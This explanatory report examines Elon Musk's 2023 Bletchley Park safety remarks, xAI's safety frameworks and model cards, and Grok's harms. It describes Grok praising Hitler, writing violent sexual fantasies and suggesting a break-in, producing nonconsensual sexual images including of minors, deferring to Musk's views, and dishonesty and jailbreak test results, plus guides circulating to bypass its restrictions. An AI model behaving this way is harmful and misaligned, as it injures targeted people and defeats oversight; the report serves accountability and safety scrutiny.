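# Elon Musk at the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit and xAI's Later Safety Record

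## What did Musk say and ask for at the 2023 AI Safety Summit?

In November 2023, Elon Musk attended the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting of governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park in England. There he called AI one of the biggest threats to humanity and asked for an independent referee to watch the companies building it. One of those companies was xAI, which Musk had founded earlier that year and which announced its chatbot, Grok, the day after the summit closed.

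The summit was the first of its kind. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain convened it to work out next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or by behaving in ways their makers did not intend, and were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They assigned developers of these models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they planned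 to measure and contain dangerous abilities, but created no inspector or penalty.

Musk had a long history in AI before the summit. He was a founding co-chair of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and left in 2018. Henshall (2023), in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, says his stated reason was a conflict of interest with Tesla, while The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023) attributes the departure to clashes over AI safety. In March 2023 he signed an open letter urging AI labs to pause the training of new, very powerful systems, as Perrigo reported in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023). Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* describes a Nevada filing of 9 March that listed him as sole director of X.AI, and the newspaper Dawn (2023)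 noted that the filing came before the letter. Some critics concluded that he wanted a pause so he could catch up.

Musk announced xAI publicly in July, along with a theory of safety. He told two members of Congress, in a discussion that Henshall quotes, that a "maximally curious" AI, one trying to understand the universe, would be "pro-humanity". This theory relies on the AI's character and has no obvious place for the referee he asked for four months later.

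xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), and became SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026) reports that Musk said in October that the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence".

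xAI had a place at the 2023 summit in its own right. The UK government's official list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes it among the companies.

### 1 November, Bletchley Park

Musk spoke publicly on both days, in different places and to different audiences, and people often quote his remarks as if they came from a single occasion. He was gloomier on the first day. According to STV News' *Elon Musk says AI one of the 'biggest threats' to humanity*, he told the PA news agency at Bletchley Park that humans are not stronger or faster than other creatures, only more intelligent, and were about to face something far more intelligent than themselves. He was not sure anyone could control such a thing, but said people could "aspire to guide it" in a good direction. He considered AI an existential risk to humanity, and potentially the most pressing one.

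His request was modest by comparison. He hoped the summit could produce an international consensus on "insight", meaning knowledge of what goes on inside the leading AI companies. A third-party referee would observe those companies and "at least sound the alarm" if it had concerns. He told reporters much the same that day, adding the word "independent", according to Reuters.

PA asked Musk whether he would press Prime Minister Rishi Sunak for any particular policy. Musk said he would not, and that he wanted a framework for insight by neutral third parties. Proposals for rules would follow, with input from the AI companies, just as all the teams in a game might be asked what rules they think are fair. He did not claim to know what the fair rules were, but said, "You've got to start with insight before you do oversight."

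The referee Musk proposed would have less power than a football referee, who can stop play and send players off. It could only observe and raise the alarm, which is a modest role given that he had just described a threat to humanity. But he offered it as a first step, and it makes sense to observe before regulating, because it is hard to write good rules for systems that no outsider has examined.

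### 2 November, Lancaster House

The following evening Sunak interviewed Musk on a small stage at Lancaster House, a government venue in London, in front of dozens of invited business leaders. TechCentral, carrying a Reuters report, treats the interview as the summit's final event. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it "ostensibly a distinct event", and the formal business at Bletchley Park had already finished. Earlier that day Musk had posted a cartoon on X in which Britain, the United States, Europe and China talk about the dangers of AI while privately wishing to develop it first. But on stage he thanked Sunak for the conference and predicted that it would go down in history as very important.

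He was milder about AI too. He said it would most likely have a positive effect and lead to an age of abundance in which nobody needed a job. In the abridged transcript published by the magazine Skeptic, he calls AI on balance "a force for good" and adds that the probability of its going bad "is not zero percent". A fuller machine transcript, which Metacast's *Latest* (2026) presents as a new interview, includes his closing estimate that AI was about 80% likely to be good and 20% likely to be bad. The estimate was offhand and can't support much, but a one in five chance of a bad outcome is still worrying, and his tone had softened more than his view of the risk.

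When Sunak asked what governments should do, Musk first set most software aside, because nobody gets hurt when a phone app crashes. According to Euronews' *Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak discuss 'disruptive force' of AI* (2023), he then said that digital superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, "does pose a risk to the public", so government has a role in safeguarding the public's interests. The edited version in Skeptic turns that statement into a question, which makes him sound less sure than he was. Regulators already supervised his work in cars, rockets and satellite communications, and he said he disagreed with less than one percent of regulations. He said people in Silicon Valley who had never dealt with a regulator were right to fear that it would be annoying, but that it was still worth having because "having a referee is a good thing".

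On Wednesday Musk described the referee as a neutral third party, but on Thursday he described it as government, with the job of making sure that someone "addressed" public safety. He did not remark on the difference and may have seen none, but it matters for anyone who wants to hold a company to his words, because a private auditor might satisfy the first version but could not satisfy the second.

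Sunak then wondered whether governments could build up expertise fast enough, which Musk thought was a fair concern. He estimated that AI's capability was growing five-fold or perhaps ten-fold a year, a speed that government "isn't used to". Even without firm regulations or any power of enforcement, he said, the ability to see what was happening and "highlight concerns to the public" would be very powerful. In a sentence that appears in the Metacast transcript but not the shorter one, he adds that it would be very good even if that were all anyone accomplished. Sunak hoped they could do better, and Musk replied, "Hopefully." Musk was describing a minimum, so it would be unfair to quote the passage as opposition to enforcement, but it does show how much he expected from publicity alone.

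Several other parts of the conversation bear on products that xAI later built. Musk said fake videos could show a person saying anything and were "sometimes more convincing than real ones", though he found the fake picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket very funny. Later, answering a founder who had seen phishing attacks grow more sophisticated, he said that AI could now pass the tests websites use to keep bots out, and that he had no good solution. He was considering a very small fee on X to make a million fake accounts expensive. A guest from Adobe then asked whether X would rejoin a project for cryptographically signing media, so that viewers could tell a camera's picture from a generated one. Musk called it a good idea. This was about as close as he came all evening to taking on a task himself, and it concerned X, not xAI.

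Musk was more positive about AI companions. He said a system that remembered every conversation, and had permission to read everything its user had ever written, would know that person better than anyone and become "a great friend". He said one of his sons had learning disabilities and trouble making friends, and that an AI friend would be great for him. Sunak called the answer surprising. Neither man discussed the risks of a company selling friendship to lonely people. Musk was more cautious about humanoid robots, which, unlike cars, can follow a person up the stairs. He wanted each robot to have a local off switch that no software update could override.

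Musk said he had "a slight bias" in favour of open source, the practice of publishing a model for anyone to run and modify, "because at least you can see what's going on". But he added that a published model is "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers", and that people have to run and test it to learn how it will behave. He did not know what to do about open models that approached human intelligence. By his own account, "insight" into an AI system, a term he favoured, has to mean testing it, and a company that only publishes the file has not done enough.

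### The testing agreement

Testing was also Sunak's main topic. In his closing address at Bletchley Park, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he said that until then only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety, and he announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to work together on testing models before release. He was more cautious on stage that evening, telling Musk that governments should "ideally" be doing such testing. Britain's new AI Safety Institute would supply the expertise. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* quotes him saying that companies should not "mark their own homework".

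xAI took part. The official record of the session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), names ten industry participants: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The list in The Irish Times leaves xAI out, but the newspaper gave only some of the names, and the government's record settles the point. It lists companies and not people, so it does not place Musk himself in the room.

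The participants agreed to less than "landmark agreement" suggests. They recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. They acknowledged that developers are responsible for devising and carrying out safety tests, and that external tests should happen both before and after release. Governments would ensure that the external tests took place, each under its own laws. No company committed to handing over a particular model by a particular date, and nobody set a consequence for declining. xAI had endorsed a principle close to what Musk was asking for in public.

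### Grok

xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) bears the date 3 November, though Fortune (2023) gave it as the 4th. The company advertised a chatbot with "a rebellious streak", live access to posts on X, and a willingness to answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. When Fortune put the matter to ChatGPT, the kinds of question it listed as off limits included propaganda, conspiracy theories and "nonsensical content". xAI called Grok a very early beta, the best it could do with two months of training, and offered it to a limited number of users in the United States.

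Grok's launch broke no agreement, though its timing looks awkward. A chatbot that jokes and answers political questions is not dangerous in the sense Musk had meant at Bletchley Park. Grok's underlying model also trailed OpenAI's GPT-4 on every benchmark for which xAI printed both scores, and the British institute had yet to build the tests it would run. In the launch announcement, xAI reported scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but no dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological or cyber attack. Near the end, the company wrote that it would "work towards developing reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use", but it gave no date or method.

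### The yardsticks

That sentence is the closest xAI came to a safety promise in the week of the summit. Musk called for a system that would cover every leading AI company, but he made no pledges on xAI's behalf. He never said that it would admit inspectors, publish its test results or hold back a model that failed. xAI made its voluntary pledges, the Seoul commitments, in May 2024.

Musk's words provide standards for judging xAI that he can hardly object to. By those standards, outsiders should be able to see what an AI company is doing, which by his reasoning includes testing its models. Someone independent should be able to raise the alarm publicly. Government should protect the public where safety is at stake, which depends more on governments than on any company, though a company can still cooperate with the responsible officials or obstruct them. If xAI falls short on any of these,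 it has not broken a promise, but it has failed to do what its founder said the whole industry needed.

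## Which safety promises has xAI made, and has it kept them?

xAI made its first safety promise with a deadline six months after Bletchley Park. On 21 May 2024, as a second AI summit opened in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies, published as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). xAI signed, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's account of which dangers it tests for, what results would count as too risky, and what it would then do. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model at all" if they could not mitigate severe risks.

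The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much stronger than the other, but it depends on the framework, because a company can't tell when to stop until it has decided what counts as too risky.

### The first framework

xAI's first draft is dated 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened in Paris, so it only just met the Seoul deadline. The draft committed the company to little. xAI (2025) described thresholds that "could be used" to manage risk and expected the policy to cover only "future models not currently in development". It planned to release an updated version within three months, and xAI (2025) repeated that plan in a copy dated 20 February.

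Counting three months from the later copy puts xAI's deadline at 20 May. xAI (2025) dated the finished version, its Risk Management Framework, 20 August. Unless an interim draft appeared, xAI missed the deadline by three months.

Some signatories did worse than xAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies. The list includes xAI but not IBM, Samsung or Mistral AI, which all signed in Seoul.

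The February draft's exclusion of models already in development mattered more than the delay. In a data disclosure attached to a later version of the framework, xAI (2025) says it began training Grok 4 around September 2024. By the draft's own wording, it did not apply to the most important model xAI released that year.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the same month that Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. It published no model card (also called a system card), the document in which a company reports a model's abilities, safety tests and limits. Leading labs typically publish one alongside a frontier model. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details, and that the company did not answer when the magazine asked whether a card existed.

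Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the release of Grok 4. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X that he appreciated xAI's scientists and engineers, but that "the way safety was handled is completely irresponsible." He objected especially to the missing system card, without which nobody outside xAI could tell what safety training the model had received.

Barak worked for a competitor, and xAI's competitors had lapses of their own. OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google had waited months to publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But xAI could hardly make OpenAI's argument about Grok 4, which was its flagship model.

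xAI was more forthcoming about a different problem. Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that. Nolan (2025), who wrote the Fortune article, quotes xAI's explanation that it had changed Grok's prompts and shared the details on the code-hosting site GitHub "for transparency". So the company was willing to show outsiders the instructions it gave the model, but not the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

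xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, the same day as the finished framework. It covers how easily people can abuse the model, whether it has worrying tendencies, and whether it has knowledge or skills that could help an attacker. That answered much of the criticism, but more than a month after the public had begun using Grok 4. The draft framework did not cover the model, so xAI can say that it broke no rule of its own. The Seoul pledge against deploying a dangerous model had no such exemption, and for those weeks outsiders had only xAI's word that it had checked.

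xAI then began publishing model cards routinely. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published in September, the company judged that the model presented "a low risk for malicious use and loss of control". For the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, xAI reused the earlier set of harmful requests and had a separate AI model grade whether Grok refused them. By April 2026, the company was also testing for harmful manipulation, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). It ran most of those tests on a single copy of the model, although customers could also use a mode in which several agents worked together.

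### How the framework works

xAI has rewritten the framework twice since August 2025. In December it renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and wrote that it complied with a new California law on AI transparency. The current version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026, takes much of its vocabulary from the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

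The June version covers four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- manipulation of people on a scale that could cause large harm

For each danger, xAI says it will work out how harm could occur, test the model, and estimate the harm's likelihood and severity. It will then decide whether the risk is "acceptable", with a margin for error. It promises a full assessment at least once a year and says it may run smaller ones after a serious incident or the release of an updated model. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it says it will not go ahead, but may instead limit the model to trusted users, add controls or repeat the assessment. After release, it may cut off accounts or temporarily shut a system down.

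That procedure is reasonable, but it sets no numerical threshold and names no benchmark, so this example comes from the December version. xAI had built a set of biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Some were harmless, while others were restricted because they touched on steps towards a weapon, such as acquiring listed pathogens or getting round export controls. To qualify for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions, so one that answered 50 out of 1,000 would fail.

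This limit is less strict than it may sound. If every restricted question had the same independent 5% chance of being answered, someone who asked twenty of them would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer is far from enough to build a weapon, though, and xAI's recent models appear to do much better than the limit. xAI reports that Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, failed to refuse 2.1% of dangerous biology questions and 3.3% of dangerous chemistry questions, and that its successor, Grok 4.6, refused them all. These figures come from xAI's own question sets, which may differ from the one behind the December limit.

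In December, xAI called the limit a criterion for deployment, but said the expected benefits of releasing a model that failed it "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". As an example, xAI said it might give trusted parties a model with dangerous cyber skills if this would help defenders more than attackers. That example is sensible, but the wording would also have allowed much less sensible exceptions.

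xAI's December threshold for honesty was very loose. A model passed if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

The June wording is firmer about consequences than the December wording, which showed what counted as failing but not whether failure would stop a release. xAI now writes that it "will only proceed" if it finds the risks acceptable, and it makes the evaluations a precondition for public release. But it no longer publishes the numbers, so outsiders can't see what counts as failing. xAI makes the final decision based on "an overall judgment".

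xAI has revised its view of the dangers. In December it wrote that its models were still worse than a human professional at offensive hacking, and it relied on a basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests. Six months later it wrote that frontier models could already meaningfully help develop exploits, and it described extra training, filters and monitoring to deal with this.

### The 2026 models and outside testing

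Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published under xAI's newer name, SpaceXAI, is dated 14 July. This six-day delay was much shorter than Grok 4's, though a model card is most useful before people start relying on the model. xAI eliminated the delay with its next release, as SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) are both dated 12 August.

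The newer model cards are fairly detailed, and some of the results are unflattering. Grok 4.6 gave in to 0.04% of standard jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5. On a different jailbreak test, its failure rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Its rate of dishonesty under pressure rose from 0.67% to 1.9%, still very low, on a version of the MASK honesty test that xAI had adjusted so that obvious role-play did not count as lying. xAI revised the card five days after publication, correcting results on four tests, including those for honesty and self-harm.

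xAI writes in the Grok 4.6 card that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry falls below the safety thresholds in its framework. The card refers readers to the June version of the framework, which has no figures. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology, up from 65.5% for Grok 4.5, but readers cannot tell how close that is to the limit.

A comparison of hacking ability also shows why outside checks are useful. The test measures whether a model can reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known software flaws. In the July card, xAI put Grok 4.5 first with 80.4%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at zero. Opus 4.8 scored zero because it had refused the tasks, which xAI disclosed in a footnote. In August, xAI instead used the other companies' own results from tests without safeguards, which raised GPT-5.5 to 81.8% and Opus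 4.8 to 78.1% and put GPT-5.5 ahead of both Grok models. xAI deserves credit for the fairer comparison, but the one it published in July was misleading.

xAI's disclosures do not show whether anyone outside the company tested Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6 for safety before release. xAI says that it gave third-party evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without restrictions and that they corroborated its findings on cyber capabilities, but it does not name them, describe their work or give dates. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, tested whether Grok 4.6 refuses radiological and nuclear questions, but xAI does not date that test either. The Grok 4.5 card names no outside safety tester.

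Yet xAI names fourteen outside evaluation partners in the Grok 4.6 card, nearly all of which measured how well the model codes, designs parts, or does office and legal work. Musk's referee was supposed to be able to warn the public, which an anonymous evaluator can't do when its findings are published only as one sentence in xAI's own document.

Other organisations can test Grok once it is on sale. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested it through the mobile app, the website and the account on X. Its *AI Risk Assessment*, published in January 2026, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". This outside testing is closer to what Musk described, but it happened after the public already had the product.

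xAI released Grok 4.7, built on a new and larger base model, on 21 September. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) the company advertises an "entirely new safeguard stack" and says the model let through only 3.3% of risky prompts on its in-house hacking test. The safety section of the announcement is two paragraphs long and links to no model card. xAI also gave selected cybersecurity partners access to the model's attack skills for defence research, which may produce useful findings, though xAI does not present it as a safety review.

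### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic outside judgement of xAI's promises. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the 2023 pause letter that Musk signed. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each company's overall score is an average of the reviewers' grades.

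xAI scored 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4, which is an F. It had received a D in the Winter 2025 edition, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Mistral joined the rankings in this edition but finished last, so the larger field does not explain the drop.

| Area | xAI | Highest grade given |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | C+ |
| Current harms | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D | B- |
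| Existential safety | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | B+ |

xAI did relatively well on paperwork. It beat the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on both risk assessment and safety frameworks, yet both finished ahead of it overall, helped by a C- each for current harms, where xAI failed. The institute had added two indicators to that area since the winter, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Part of xAI's fall may therefore reflect a change in what the reviewers were asked to grade.

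Their main criticism of the framework was that "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions", which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also saw "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, particularly the lack of data on whether Grok could automate AI research. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the Index lists no progress highlights for xAI.

xAI published its current framework four weeks after the reviewers' evidence cut-off. The framework's promise to proceed only if risks are acceptable partly addresses their main criticism, but without published thresholds, outsiders cannot check whether xAI is keeping it. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards also fill part of the gap on automated AI research. xAI reports, for example, that an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours testing 297 changes to speed up its own operation, three of which the company now uses. But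 xAI presents this as a selling point, does not include automated AI research among the framework's four dangers, and names no result that would make it pause.

The reviewers also found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". This doesn't prove that xAI lacks one, because the company did not return the institute's survey, which asked about safety teams, and somebody at xAI evidently runs the tests in its model cards. xAI could have clarified this by answering the survey, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did.

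A former xAI engineer alleges that the company fired him after he raised concerns about Grok and wider AI risks (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). His claim alone does not establish why he lost his job. If the allegation is true, it would be hard to reconcile with the December framework, in which xAI said that employees could report breaches anonymously and with protection from retaliation.

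The grades are expert opinions, and the institute keeps each reviewer's marks confidential, so the gap between xAI's 0.65 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 should not count for much. xAI's gap with Anthropic, which came first with 2.66, is harder to attribute to reviewers' personal preferences. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, and six of the nine, including xAI and Meta, failed. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

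## What harm has Grok caused, and how did xAI respond?

xAI wrote its safety framework mainly to prevent catastrophes. The harm that Grok has actually caused is of a more ordinary kind. In May 2025 it inserted a racist conspiracy theory into replies about unrelated subjects, and in July it praised Hitler. From the turn of 2026 it produced sexualised images of real people, including children, on a huge scale. None of this is the loss of control over superhuman AI that Musk mainly warned of in 2023. It does bear on two simpler matters: how well xAI tests a product before release, and who can change it afterwards.

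### "White genocide", May 2025

On 14 May 2025, people who asked Grok about baseball and other everyday subjects on X got answers about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that somebody is organising the killing of the country's white minority. There is no good evidence for this claim. The answers spread quickly because anyone on X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. The episode lasted less than a day.

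The cause was an edit to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before any user's message. When someone tags Grok, xAI's software places the system prompt above the user's post, and the model, which is trained to follow the system prompt, replies to the combined text. Every conversation starts with the same prompt, so adding a sentence to it changes Grok's behaviour for all users at once.

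Editing the prompt is also tempting because it is far cheaper than retraining the model. *MechaHitler*, a video documentary by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, describes two earlier attempts in February 2025. xAI first tried to stop Grok from suggesting that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Two days later, Grok had instructions to suppress claims that Musk spread misinformation, and users found them.

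In May, xAI said in a statement on X that someone had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m., directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. 80,000 Hours points out that Musk had been encouraging people to discuss the topic, but that doesn't show that he ordered the edit.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These were sensible measures, and many AI companies do not publish their prompts.

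### "MechaHitler", July 2025

The new checks failed within eight weeks. According to 80,000 Hours, an engineer changed Grok's live code at about 11 p.m. California time on Monday 7 July, and the change accidentally began feeding the chatbot discarded instructions. It was already morning in Poland, where users noticed Grok swearing about a politician. By 8 a.m. in California, a fake account with a Jewish-sounding surname had posted something meant to cause outrage. When tagged, Grok made antisemitic remarks about the name.

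Users then competed to see what else they could get Grok to say. It recommended Hitler as the man to deal with the "problem", denied the Holocaust and called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game. It also wrote violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, and suggested a way to break into his home. Stancil said he saw hundreds of Grok's posts about himself. xAI turned off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the change.

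xAI apologised on 12 July and quoted the stray instructions. One told Grok that it was "maximally based", internet slang for being blunt and not caring who disapproves. Others told it not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The instruction about tone helps explain why things got worse during the day, because an extremist who wrote to Grok would get a reply in the same style. 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok may also have searched X for current posts and picked up its own most notorious answers, but nobody outside xAI knows enough about the system to confirm this.

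xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. That is only partly convincing, since an instruction to be blunt can't bring out praise of Hitler unless training has left the model capable of it. Musk seemed to accept as much. Hours after Grok's text replies returned, he said he had given up on fixing the problem through the system prompt, because several hours of trying had shown it was too hard.

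Of the checks from May, publishing the prompts did some good. On 7 July, before the trouble began, news outlets were already reporting a new line in the public version that told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". But the discarded instructions were not in the public version, so no outside reader could have caught them. The review process evidently did not stop a code change from attaching a different prompt. Despite the monitoring team, nobody at xAI realised anything was wrong until the morning, and Grok kept replying until mid-afternoon.

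Software companies commonly test a change on a small share of users and reverse it if something looks wrong. Grok's answers were so crude that a few dozen test questions would probably have revealed the problem. xAI said it had removed the old code and reworked the system, and it published the new prompt.

This episode comes closest of the three to what Musk feared, because for most of a day xAI's own staff neither intended nor understood what Grok was doing. But Grok was following bad instructions and had no aims of its own, and it could not stop xAI from switching it off. xAI faced few consequences. Twenty members of Congress asked for an explanation, and a week later the US Defense Department announced contracts with four AI companies, including xAI.

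### Sexualised images, from December 2025

Grok's tools for generating and editing images became available to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Users could tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask it to show the person in a bikini or underwear, and Grok would post the result as a public reply. On stage in 2023, Musk had named convincing fakes of real people among his worries.

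Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises the court complaint of Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com. She alleges that, under a photograph of her in a fur coat and hijab, Grok posted pictures of her in lingerie, without her hijab, and with a racial slur on her forehead. She says that when she reported the pictures, X at first hid them only from her. She has yet to prove these allegations in court.

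The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group with a long-running dispute with Musk. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including 23,000 of children. CCDH classified a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted, then scaled up the result. This implies that the sample contained about a hundred images of children, so the true number could be about a fifth above or below 23,000 from sampling error alone.

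CCDH's definition was broad. It counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as explicit scenes, so many of the images would not be illegal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but CCDH's figure was an estimate rather than a minimum, and its category was broader than CSAM. The New York Times published a lower figure on the same day as CCDH, which Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*, gives as at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The two figures cover different people and periods, but both are in the millions.

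This time Grok did what its users asked, without any stray code, and xAI had failed to make it refuse. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that this was deliberate, pointing to a "spicy mode" that he says the company built to produce nudity. No court has tested that claim. There is also evidence that few people at xAI worked on safety. Vergnolle cites internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and 80,000 Hours separately counted two dedicated safety researchers at xAI.

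This is also the clearest failure of testing before release. Anyone can check in a few minutes whether an image tool will undress a person in a photograph, whereas checking whether a model could help build a weapon takes specialists. Sexual imagery is not among the four dangers in xAI's framework, so a model could pass all of the framework's tests and still produce these images. X had its own legal duty to look for such risks. It has filed three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, and according to Vergnolle none of them assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

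### The restrictions

Musk at first joined in. Techdirt, a technology blog, recounts that he asked Grok to put his head on a picture of a man in a bikini and replied "perfect" to the result. X's first official response put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement from the start of January in which X warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

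Malaysia and Indonesia then announced temporary bans, and the company restricted the image tools for users who did not pay. By mid-January, according to *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix*, X had introduced technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people. It had blocked Grok from generating images of people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such images are illegal.

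The New York Times reported in January that the number of images fell considerably after the limit on non-paying users, but that the later block did not cover Grok's separate app and website. xAI built that block within weeks of the backlash, which suggests that it could have built one before launch.

Reuters later found that Grok would still make sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to getting round Grok's restrictions were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

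*X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a September New York Times report on a review by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which found that Grok was still generating banned content. The finding doesn't show whether the volume was close to that of early January.

Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them.

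### Investigations and penalties

By early December 2026, neither Britain's regulator nor the European Commission had fined X or xAI over the images.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to block a site. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with a further update due before the end of the year. In October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X. X fixed this flaw immediately, though Ofcom said it was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

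Ofcom's investigation of X does not cover xAI because of the limited scope of Britain's Online Safety Act, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*. In this case, Ofcom can therefore penalise X, the platform that spread the images, but not xAI, the company that built the model.

As of 3 December, the European Commission had not decided its investigation under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle argued that day that the law would lose credibility if a case about child abuse images ended without serious consequences. The Commission has already fined X €120 million, but for breaking transparency rules. The US government is backing Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the same week as Vergnolle's article.

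Police searched X's Paris office in February as part of a separate inquiry by French prosecutors, which covers sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial by Grok as well as X's algorithms, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May, according to Reuters, the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, xAI and X under formal investigation, which is a step short of a trial.

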